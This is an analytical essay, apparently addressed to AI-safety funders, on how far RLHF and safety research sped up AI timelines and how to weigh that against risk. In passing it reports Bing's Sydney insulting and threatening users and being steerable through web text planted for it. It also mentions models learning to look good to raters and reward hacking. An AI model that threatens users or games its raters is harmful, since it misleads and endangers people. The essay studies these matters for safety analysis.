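Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and in early 2023 he published a defence of his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with help from AI systems, to judge what a system does, and for developers to train it to act in ways that get good judgments. This could fail because people misjudge the consequences, or because a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to objected that human judgments cost too much. They thought the approach was impractical, so they were not interested in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to remove that obstacle.

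He claims that more ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same machinery as RLHF, and that a working version of the basic method lets researchers find out which of the predicted failures occur. He says it also gives them practice in turning theory into working systems, which he thinks the field will need even if its eventual solution looks nothing like RLHF.

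He weighed these benefits against the charge that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. He thought RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue, because imitation of good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected it to matter more over time, but by then it would be increasingly certain that somebody else would have developed it. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to keeping taxes needlessly painful so that voters will oppose new ones. He expected faster change later to offset much of any delay, because the delay would create an overhang.

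A separate worry is that RLHF covers up problems, because models learn to look good to raters and developers lose their reason to search for deeper solutions. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak raters, to study the failures. He also doubted that superficial problems push people towards deep fixes, since in practice people try the next hack.

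In a footnote he made what he called wild guesses about how much he had sped up AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI might put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top 10. He estimated that he had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period, or perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

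One argument against Christiano's work on RLHF is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and done something else meanwhile, since most of the research that was supposed to build on it did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. Christiano conceded that this argument was better than the usual ones. He had expected the follow-up research to work with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need.

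### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where people debate AI risk, was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little to revenue. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between it and GPT-3, so he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He rejected the idea that the method was bound to arrive anyway. He said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was nearly two and a half years). He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

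Habryka also recalled, while allowing that he might be misremembering, that in earlier conversations Christiano had doubted RLHF would have a large commercial effect, because profit-minded researchers would otherwise already have been working on it. If Habryka remembers correctly, ChatGPT is evidence against Christiano's forecast, and it also suggests that safety researchers cannot assume a technique has little commercial value just because industry is ignoring it.

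His best-known estimate is that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He later explained how he would defend it. He guessed that companies and investors would put $200 billion to $500 billion into AI in 2023, and that such totals vary by about half ($100 billion to $250 billion) depending on market conditions and how well products do. He attributed half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. Ten billion dollars is 8% to 20% of the amount he attributed to products, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product to date. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after an analyst reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users.

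Christiano first objected that if GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and better chips all received credit on this scale, together they would explain far more variation than there is. He then partly corrected himself, noting that the squares of independent influences add, so a hundred influences worth $10 billion each produce a typical swing of $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. He had also thought Habryka was counting a narrower pool of money. Once Habryka explained that he meant the whole industry, Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

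The remaining step was to estimate how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Christiano thought 2% to 5% more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by under a week if the increase lasted only one year. His overall guess was that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka believed the new money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also allowed for some chance that ChatGPT had made a large difference to the race between Google and Microsoft, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks.

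| Figure | Whose guess | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano | The speed-up from his own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 |
| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano | The delay to AGI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka | How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT, including the parts that RLHF did not cause |
| About $10 billion | Habryka | Extra investment across the AI industry because of ChatGPT (unrelated to Microsoft's deal for the same sum) |
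| At least half | Habryka | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact |

None of these figures is an estimate of how much RLHF as a whole shortened timelines. Habryka's numbers imply at least 4 to 8 weeks, if RLHF's share of the lost time equals its share of the impact. Christiano gave no share, but he thought supervised tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If we assume a share of a tenth, purely for illustration, his figure for ChatGPT would imply less than three days. They differ by a factor of four to eight on how much ChatGPT shortened timelines, and perhaps by a similar factor on how much of that to attribute to RLHF. Experiments can help estimate RLHF's share, but not how many weeks were lost.

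### What reinforcement learning added to imitation

The best-controlled evidence comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues compared their finished model with one given only supervised tuning. Both had 175 billion parameters and came from the same GPT-3, and contractors preferred the finished model 73% of the time. By the formula above, that is a gap of one point of reward. A gap that size is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least for OpenAI's data in early 2022.

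A company without RLHF could have improved its model further, however. It could have paid for demonstrations on more than OpenAI's 13,000 prompts, or written better instructions for the model. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text to place before GPT-3's prompts. With the best text, which one of them found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%, which closed a good part of the gap.

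In the exchange, Christiano relied on a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the side-by-side comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Others pointed out that OpenAI might have trained the two on different data or improved text-davinci-003 in other ways. The supervised tuning of text-davinci-002 also included imitation of model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models had therefore learned from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what a chatbot would have been like without any.

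Researchers also had other ways to use feedback before ChatGPT came out. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method without reinforcement learning. A person writes a comment on an answer, the model produces several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the comment, and the model learns to imitate it. In one test, models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 35.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. So a model that people strongly prefer overall may be no better at following a particular kind of instruction.

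One participant in the exchange suggested that RLHF does less to improve good answers than to prevent terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model based on its terrible answers. This would explain how modest average differences could have large commercial effects. The InstructGPT results are mixed. When a task supplied all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. But in a test of toxic language, the least toxic model had supervised tuning but no RLHF, possibly because its answers were very short or broken. Neither result shows how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave.

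### The chat window

Christiano gave more weight to other factors than to the training method. ChatGPT was easy to try, and OpenAI had built it for conversation with ordinary users, whereas the earlier models were for programmers. Few people had noticed how much language models had improved, so when the public finally saw one, years of progress seemed to arrive at once. He thought people would have noticed the progress sooner or later, probably with GPT-4 if not with ChatGPT.

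People at OpenAI have described the launch in similar terms. Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, called ChatGPT no more capable, fundamentally, than what came before, and said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled urging developers to build a product around dialogue and finding that nobody quite did. (OpenAI's own rules had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which cannot have helped.)

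These recollections do not settle how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, only days before ChatGPT, so the public had little time to use the reinforcement-learning version without a chat interface. Leike also said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more aligned with what people want to do with it, and his colleague John Schulman said that it inferred users' intentions more readily, both of which are qualities RLHF aims to produce.

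OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success, with a million people signing up in the first five days, is also ambiguous evidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes reports that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 and revived it only when other products failed to catch on internally. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that none of the staff had been especially taken with it. If the people who knew the model best saw nothing special, the training method was probably not an obvious advance. But they worked with such models every day, and one of them remarked that it is easy to forget how surprising the models are to everyone else.

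### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in Bing that sometimes called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. The release looked like a natural experiment on the effect of RLHF. Habryka had read an outside commentator's guess that Microsoft had trained the bot for a few months by supervised tuning, without RLHF. If so, he argued, Sydney was what a company could expect from the next best method, and it was not fit to sell. ChatGPT had faced similarly hostile users for longer and had behaved much better.

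Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained the bot. Even if the guess was right, there were other possible explanations for the bot's failures. The commentator who had made the guess thought Microsoft had done the supervised tuning badly, and a second participant agreed. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through reinforcement learning. Sydney also searched the web, so users could steer it by publishing text for it to find, which was impossible with ChatGPT at the time. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the whole explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the bot with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

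The episode does support the narrower point that a model's average quality on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to its worst behaviour under attack. The modest gap between the two text-davinci models is therefore weak evidence that RLHF was commercially unimportant. But the episode involved only one badly behaved product, which had a search engine attached and was trained by an unknown method, so it cannot show that supervised tuning would have failed at OpenAI.

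### Who else might have built it

Christiano was confident that someone would have used RLHF or something equally good. He pointed to Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano thought he would have reached the idea without any safety research. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had made a strong case that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams with no ties to Christiano or OpenAI.

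The research papers show that the idea of learning from human feedback was widely shared. Christiano and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier studies of learning from human ratings or preferences. Ziegler and colleagues report that Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser by nearly the same method at the same time. They also cite researchers who had used human judgments as rewards for translation in 2018 and for dialogue in 2019. The papers do not show anyone outside OpenAI's circle doing this with very large language models. DeepMind described a chatbot trained with human feedback, Sparrow, in September 2022, so Habryka's list of laboratories is incomplete. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and one of Sparrow's authors, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models.

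So other groups would very likely have developed RLHF anyway, but the papers don't show when. They are equally consistent with a delay of three months or three years. Christiano said that developing it sooner was part of the point, because it let safety researchers move on to harder problems.

### What later methods show

Developers have since found ways to learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several of them, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPO uses the same penalty as RLHF. With that penalty, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*/β). Solving for the reward gives

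*r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant*

The constant is the same for all answers to a given prompt. The formula for a contractor's choice between A and B contains only the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels. This leaves a formula for human preferences in terms of the model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a 2024 method, needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or not, rather than comparisons between answers.

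DPO supports Christiano's view to the extent that it shows a simpler substitute was possible. A laboratory that had never heard of PPO could have trained a good chatbot on human comparisons. But DPO also counts against him because, unlike imitation of good dialogues, it still needs people to judge which of two answers is better, and its derivation starts from the objective that the RLHF papers had made standard. The fact that DPO existed in 2023 therefore doesn't show that someone would have found an equally good method in 2022 if nobody had worked on RLHF.

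Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has different origins from RLHF. OpenAI explained in 2022 that ChatGPT's plausible errors were hard to fix, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often provide one by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code. Developers now use rewards based on these checks, which need no human raters, to improve models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 model made the approach widely known in January 2025. Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2015 onwards that had already trained language systems on automatic scores for translations and summaries, so this line of research would have existed without RLHF.

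Work on RLHF may still have helped OpenAI train reasoning models sooner, because the human-feedback team had to build a good deal of infrastructure to run reinforcement learning on large language models. Any such speedup would count as spillover from RLHF, and neither man's figure for ChatGPT includes it. It would also be a more direct contribution to capabilities than making a chatbot pleasant to use. No one has published an estimate of its size.

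Training after the initial stage did become more important, as Christiano had predicted for RLHF. By 2024, GPT-4's Elo rating, which is based on votes in head-to-head comparisons, had risen by about 100 points since its release, enough to win about 64% of comparisons with the original version. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, which includes RLHF but also better data, more data and repeated rounds of deployment. He did not say how much was due to RLHF alone.

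### How much of the dispute the evidence settles

RLHF made language models considerably more useful to customers at a small fraction of the cost of training them. The InstructGPT experiments support this well, and they also show that reinforcement learning improved the models beyond what OpenAI's supervised tuning had achieved. Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well was too strong for the models people had tested. Habryka's claim that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was also too strong, because ChatGPT had a newer base model, conversational training data and a chat window, and it was free.

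Research on human feedback therefore probably brought the chatbot boom forward somewhat. RLHF's share depends on how many people would have used a free chatbot with supervised tuning alone, which no experiment measured. Habryka's "at least half" and Christiano's view that the effect would have been very similar without RLHF are their own judgments.

The estimates in dollars and weeks are less grounded in data. Habryka's $10 billion depends on guesses about total investment and how much of it varies with products. His 8 to 16 weeks depends on a multiplier he said he was hugely uncertain about. Christiano's one to four weeks is also a guess, and his estimate of a few days covers one person's work over four years. A funder would be wrong to quote either the few days or the 16 weeks as the speedup from RLHF, because both estimates measure something else.

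## How much risk does a faster timeline add?

A funder can't subtract weeks from a reduction in risk. She first needs a view on how much safer the world would be if advanced AI arrived later. With that, the conversion is simple:

*added risk = weeks of acceleration × (risk removed by a year's delay / 52)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Each week of acceleration then adds about 0.04 percentage points. Christiano's guess that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks would imply 0.04 to 0.15 percentage points of added risk, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would imply about 0.3 to 0.6. Work that causes such an acceleration does harm on balance unless its direct effect removes more risk than the acceleration adds.

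The direct effects of single projects are much smaller than these numbers. The funder in the first section gave one point for each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a percentage point is worth 10,000 points on her scale. A lost week subtracts 385 points and a lost day 55. Her interpretability grant, which scored 10, would lose its whole benefit if it brought advanced AI forward by a little over four hours. For the policy campaign, which scored 20, the figure is just under nine hours.

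Nobody can tell whether a single grant brings AI forward by a few hours, so it is easier to consider safety research as a whole. The estimate that safety research might speed up progress by 1% gave 36 days over ten years, which adds 0.2 percentage points of risk at the same rate. If a decade of safety research by a tenth of the AI field removes more risk than that, the average safety project also reduces risk on net, since its direct effect and its spillover are both shares of those totals. The funder then only has to judge whether her grant has an unusually high ratio of spillover to safety benefit.

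The weakest number in all of this is the 2. Some people think a year's delay would do nothing for safety, or would make things worse. If its value could be anything from −1 to +2 percentage points, the added risk looks like this:

| Risk removed by a year's delay | 1 week sooner | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
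| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 point (delay adds risk) | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.31 |

The sign is now unknown, but 16 weeks adds at most 0.62 percentage points of risk and removes at most 0.31. A project with a direct effect of 1 percentage point is worth doing in every row, while one with a direct effect of 0.2 is worth doing only in some. A funder who leaves out the timeline effect is in practice choosing the row of zeros. The range isn't centred on zero, so it provides no special reason to choose that row. If she thought every value from −1 to +2 equally likely, the average would be +0.5, and 16 weeks would add 0.15 percentage points of risk.

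### State risks and transition risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, each additional year with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk, which Toby Ord later called a transition risk, comes from leaving that condition, and waiting can reduce it if people use the time to prepare. Building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) carries a transition risk, but a superintelligence that works as intended might end many state risks.

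The trade-off has a simple mathematical form in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a model that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits to Binder (2021). Humanity has to survive until the system is built and then survive building it, so

*chance of coming through = chance of surviving until then × chance that the transition goes well*

Waiting lowers humanity's chance of surviving until the transition but raises its chance of surviving the transition itself. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second chance rises faster, in proportion, than the first falls. If other dangers destroy humanity at a rate of *h* a year, and safety work reduces the transition risk at a rate of *k* a year, the best time to build is when the transition risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *k*). In the model's example, *h* is 0.1% and *k* is 10%, so the best time is when the risk is about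 1%. Building earlier or later than that lowers humanity's overall chance of survival.

The same two rates show where a figure like 2 percentage points could come from. The table gives the effect of waiting one year. The last column replaces the chance of human extinction with the chance that a person alive today is still alive after a successful transition. It uses a death rate of 0.8% a year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and a population of about eight billion.

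| Transition risk if AI is built now | Gain from a year's delay for humanity's survival | Gain for a person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +4.9 points | +4.6 points |
| 20% | +1.9 points | +1.3 points |
| 5% | +0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| 1% | 0.0 points | −0.7 points |

Much of the disagreement about spillover comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In the second row, a year of safety work lowers the transition risk from 20% to 18%, and the other dangers offset a little of the gain. So someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% and thinks it falls by a tenth each year should value a year's delay at close to 2 percentage points. Someone who agrees about everything else but puts the risk at 1% should be indifferent to the delay.

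The background rate of extinction risk matters too. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, quotes a 2015 argument by Nick Beckstead that advanced AI could protect the world from other catastrophes, so getting it sooner would mean less time exposed to them. If the extinction risk from those catastrophes were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the gain in the 5% row would become a loss of 0.5 points. In 2014 Bostrom thought state risks were low compared with the risk from AI, which was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to his book, offers as a counterpoint the Great Filter, which is whatever explains why we see no other advanced civilisations. If the filter lies in humanity's future and isn't AI, the state risks are higher than they look.

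Bostrom's 2026 paper seems much more favorable to speed, but it addresses a different question because it considers only the interests of people who are already alive. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would be better for them than never launching it, as long as the risk of everyone dying was below about 97%. When waiting is also an option, the best choice in his models is often a delay of months or a few years. The best delay is longest when safety progresses at an intermediate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves too little if it is very slow.

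These models exaggerate the cost of short delays because of a simplifying assumption that one person in forty dies each year. That rate matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but it is about three times the current death rate, since most people alive today will die decades from now. At one in forty, the gain for a living person in the 20% row would fall from 1.3 points to about zero. The current death rate is a better guide for a delay of weeks.

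The paper has also provoked moral objections. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats it as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own imply any particular policy. When valuing AI safety work, the analysis matters mainly to funders who give living people priority. The middle column is better suited to funders who care most about the long-run future.

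### What a year would buy

The models assume a rate of safety progress, so they can't be used to tell whether a year's delay would make AI safer. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks it plausibly would. She argues that a year's delay gives the world about eight billion more person-years, and even a tiny part of that spent on making AI safer would be a lot of work. Relations between countries also change often, so each year brings new chances to agree on rules they could not agree on today. Public opinion can shift in weeks, as it did about the pandemic in February 2020, and a year of delay might lead people to allow several more.

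Grace also rejects the assumption that slowing a valuable technology is radical or hopeless. Her examples of technologies that have been slowed include human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She suspects that when regulation or public distaste slows something down, the delay is often much longer than a year or two. Still, her conclusion is only a tentative yes, and she mainly wants people to think about the question.

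Several of these benefits are all-or-nothing. A treaty, for example, either exists when a dangerous system is ready or it doesn't, so most single weeks would make no difference. But a funder who has no idea which week will matter should count each one as 1/52 of the value of the full year.

The best-known argument on the other side concerns overhang. As an invented example, suppose effective computing power normally grows tenfold a year, and a law stops large training runs for two years while better chips and methods still triple the available power each year. When the law lapses, developers can use nine times as much effective computing power as before, nearly a year's normal growth in a single jump. The two-year pause has delayed AI by only about one year, and nobody has had time to get used to the systems in between. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire.

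Christiano worried that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. He thought that if AI systems had stayed bad at doing what people want, the public would have underestimated them for longer and then changed its mind more abruptly. He also preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since cheap training leaves room for spending to grow very quickly afterwards.

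A funder should avoid counting the catching up twice. Christiano's estimate that AGI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without ChatGPT should already include any later catching up. The jumpiness of progress is a separate reason to put a lower value on a year's delay, and how much lower depends on what causes the delay. A ban on training lets unused chips and ideas pile up, but less piles up when a safety team decides not to publish a training trick, because the trick is part of what developers lack.

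Christiano's other main reason for discounting early delay was that most useful safety work will happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems, where they can study deception and reward hacking (exploiting errors in the training signal) directly. His own experience with the research meant to follow RLHF supports this. Grace lists related arguments. If the world can only slow down for a limited time, it may be better to do so later. And if the money for AI grows at a fixed pace, pushing ahead now uses up slack and makes later progress slower, which gives researchers more time to study informative systems. She thinks these arguments could go either way and knows of no decisive analysis.

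If careful developers slow down and careless ones don't, the careful ones lose the lead that would have let them stop and test. Grace modeled this in a simple spreadsheet. In one version, the rival spends everything on capabilities, and half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player has a 50% chance of finishing first if it spends nothing on safety, and no chance if it spends everything on safety. The player still does best by working only on safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace doubts that her models are very good, and other settings give different answers. The result depends heavily on whether the rival would use the safety work.

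Most of the harms people fear from a pause don't apply to avoiding spillover. Bostrom lists fourteen, including work going underground, a military exemption that makes AI more secretive, cheating on an international agreement and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. These come from the politics of stopping an industry. If a researcher's choice of project delays AI by two weeks, nobody has to enforce anything. Of the harms on the list, only overhang and longer exposure to existing dangers clearly still apply. So a person can consistently oppose a pause and still count two weeks of acceleration as a harm.

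### A week in 2018 and a week in 2026

The conversion treats every week as equal, but Christiano did not. He argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, partly because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. That sounds right, though the harm depends on which week the acceleration removes.

If a discovery in 2018 moves every later advance forward by a week, the world spends one week less with AI systems as weak as those of 2018. The period between the first good chatbots and dangerous AI starts a week earlier but lasts just as long. If safety research advances mainly because researchers get better systems to study, the world loses only a week in which little useful work would have been done. But some preparations, such as training researchers and passing laws, take years however capable the latest model is. Dangerous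 AI then arrives with a week less of this preparation done, and the lost week is the last one, when the most people are working. If the field does 1 unit of useful work a week in 2018 and 30 a week near the end (invented figures), the discovery loses 1 unit if progress depends on better systems and 30 if it depends on calendar time. Christiano's remark therefore relies on his view that the speed of safety research depends on how capable the available systems are.

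On both accounts, an acceleration in 2026 removes a busy week of research. Tests by Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI suggest that AI systems can now do some research too. With their help, both safety and capabilities teams can do more in a week than they could in 2018.

Faster research also reduces the number of weeks a discovery saves. An idea as good as Hyena would save about five weeks if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, but only two and a half if AI systems pushed growth to a hundredfold a year. A late discovery therefore tends to save fewer weeks than the same discovery made early, though more happens in each week. Whether it adds more risk overall depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research.

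If Bostrom's models are right, the most valuable weeks for safety work are still to come. He expects moderate progress until developers have a system ready to deploy as AGI, then a burst lasting weeks to months while researchers study that system, then about a year of fairly fast progress before returns diminish. In some of his scenarios, the best plan is to hurry to the point where the system is ready and pause there. Suppose the transition risk is 20% and a year of ordinary safety work reduces it by a tenth. Losing a week of that work adds about 0.04 percentage points of risk. If work during the burst reduces the risk at a rate that would halve it in a year, losing the first week of the burst raises the risk by about 0.26 percentage points, more than six times as much.

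Spillover that speeds up every developer equally mostly removes ordinary weeks, because the leader reaches the pause sooner with the same lead over its rivals. Spillover that helps only the followers can shorten the pause. At these invented rates, a published result that lets a careless company catch up by one week could do as much harm as one that brings AI forward by six weeks for everyone, even though it doesn't change when the first dangerous system arrives. A funder who looks only at timelines would miss this harm unless she also counted it as a race effect.

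## Would someone else have caused the same acceleration anyway?

A lost week counts against a project only if the project caused the loss. Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company can say that her work didn't cause it, because the company would have hired somebody else to do the same thing. This is the replaceability argument. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), used to explain it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken her place, so her choice to become a surgeon saved fewer than 100 lives.

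For a safety researcher with an offer from an AI lab, the argument goes like this:

1. If she declines, the lab will fill the post with someone else.
2. That person will do much the same work.
3. The lab's models will therefore improve just as fast without her, so the acceleration is not her effect.
4. She may therefore leave the acceleration out when she values the job.

The surgeon example shows only that her effect is smaller than it looks, but the lab researcher's defence requires an effect of zero, or close to it. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful careers. In 2015 it gave up that claim and apologised, pointing out that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. It added that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the top candidate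 may be much better than the runner-up.

### How many jobs does one more worker add?

Economists have a way to estimate how much of her work would have happened without her. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs of a given kind are created, on average, when one more person offers to do that work. In a competitive market, the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers create jobs and some other workers leave for another field.

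Suppose 1,000 people work in a field. Let *D* be the percentage by which employers expand hiring when wages fall by 1%, and *S* the percentage of workers who leave when wages fall by 1%. (These are the sizes of the elasticities of demand and supply.) If wages fall by *x* percent, employers create 10*Dx* jobs and 10*Sx* workers leave. Together these have to make room for exactly one newcomer, so 10*Dx* + 10*Sx* = 1. The jobs that employers create are then

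*jobs added = D / (S + D)*

and the rest of the room comes from people who leave.

| *D* | *S* | Jobs added | Other workers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | above 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If 1,000 extra applicants lead to 500 extra jobs, each applicant adds half a job in expectation. One more applicant usually has no effect on how many people a company hires, but occasionally leads it to open another post.

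Complete replacement needs *D* to be zero, or *S* to be enormous compared with *D*. When *D* is zero, the cause is usually a rule that stops the market from adjusting, such as a fixed number of training places for doctors, a cap on licences or a binding minimum wage. The same might happen at a lab that decides on 20 safety posts and attracts 50 suitable applicants. But labs can also hire without a quota. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes companies, such as the trading firm Jane Street, that hire as many qualified people as they can find. Taking a job there displaces nobody and adds close to one job.

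I don't know of any estimate of *D* and *S* for AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours guesses that a newcomer adds more than half a job in the charity sector, because people who badly want to work there don't leave over a small pay cut, and less than half in banking, where skills transfer easily. Safety researchers probably want to work in their particular field, as charity workers do, but could also find work with many other employers, as bankers could. Estimates are unreliable even for much better-studied jobs. One study put the supply elasticity of nurses to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later study put it at 0.1. If *D* is 1, a new nurse adds between 0.2 and 0.4 of a job by the earlier estimates and 0.9 by the later one.

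Evidence from hiring in general counts mildly against full replacement. Lazarus, who designed the economic model for Jäger and Heining's 2022 study of what happens after workers die, takes the findings as evidence that replacing an employee is costly. But an employee's sudden death disrupts an employer more than a candidate's turning down an offer, so the findings apply more to experienced staff than to applicants. For AI safety, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* notes that the necessary data, on applicants' success rates and on how candidates vary in quality, are currently unavailable.

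How replaceable a researcher is also depends on whether we consider a single lab or AI research as a whole. Someone who joins one lab instead of another adds one person to the lab she joins but none to the field. For spillover that speeds up everyone, the relevant labor market is the whole field, and she may be almost fully replaceable. A race effect depends on who is ahead, so the relevant market is the single lab, where she may not be replaceable at all.

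The runner-up for a job takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on down a chain. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this the Iteration Effect. If the runner-up for a safety post joins a capabilities team, the researcher who took the post has sped up AI, even if her own work is harmless. If he studies alignment at a university instead, she has added to safety research there. The simple argument covers only the first step in this chain, and it is hard to see why the effects of the later steps should cancel out.

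### If the harm would have happened anyway, so would the good

If premises 1 and 2 are true and the replacement would have done the same work, then the safety benefit would also have happened anyway, and there was no reason to take the job. MacAskill (2013) applies the same argument to good works in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, the difference she makes is one life a week.

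A consistent valuation subtracts the replacement from both sides of the account:

*value of taking the job = extra safety − X × extra capabilities*

Here "extra" means compared with the replacement, and *X* is again the harm of one unit of capabilities in units of safety. Say the researcher would produce 10 units of safety and 3 of spillover. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| If she declines | Extra safety | Extra spillover | Value if *X* = 2 | Value if *X* = 4 |
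|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post stays empty | 10 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Her replacement produces 60% as much of both | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Her replacement causes the same spillover but produces only 6 units of safety | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Her replacement produces 9 units of safety but only 1 of spillover | 1 | 2 | −3 | −7 |

In the second row, replaceability shrinks the job's benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether the job is worth taking or harmful compared with a case where the post would have stayed empty. A researcher who can only say "someone like me would do it" has therefore given no reason to ignore the spillover while still counting the safety benefit.

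She has to claim that she is in the third row, where her replacement would speed up AI just as much but do less for safety. This is sometimes plausible. A replacement who doesn't care about catastrophic risk might chase safety scores that look good in a product launch, and might train a model to hide a problem that she would have tried to fix. But the fourth row is also possible. A brilliant engineer may do a safety job that dozens of people could do almost as well, while giving colleagues ideas about training that no one else would have had.

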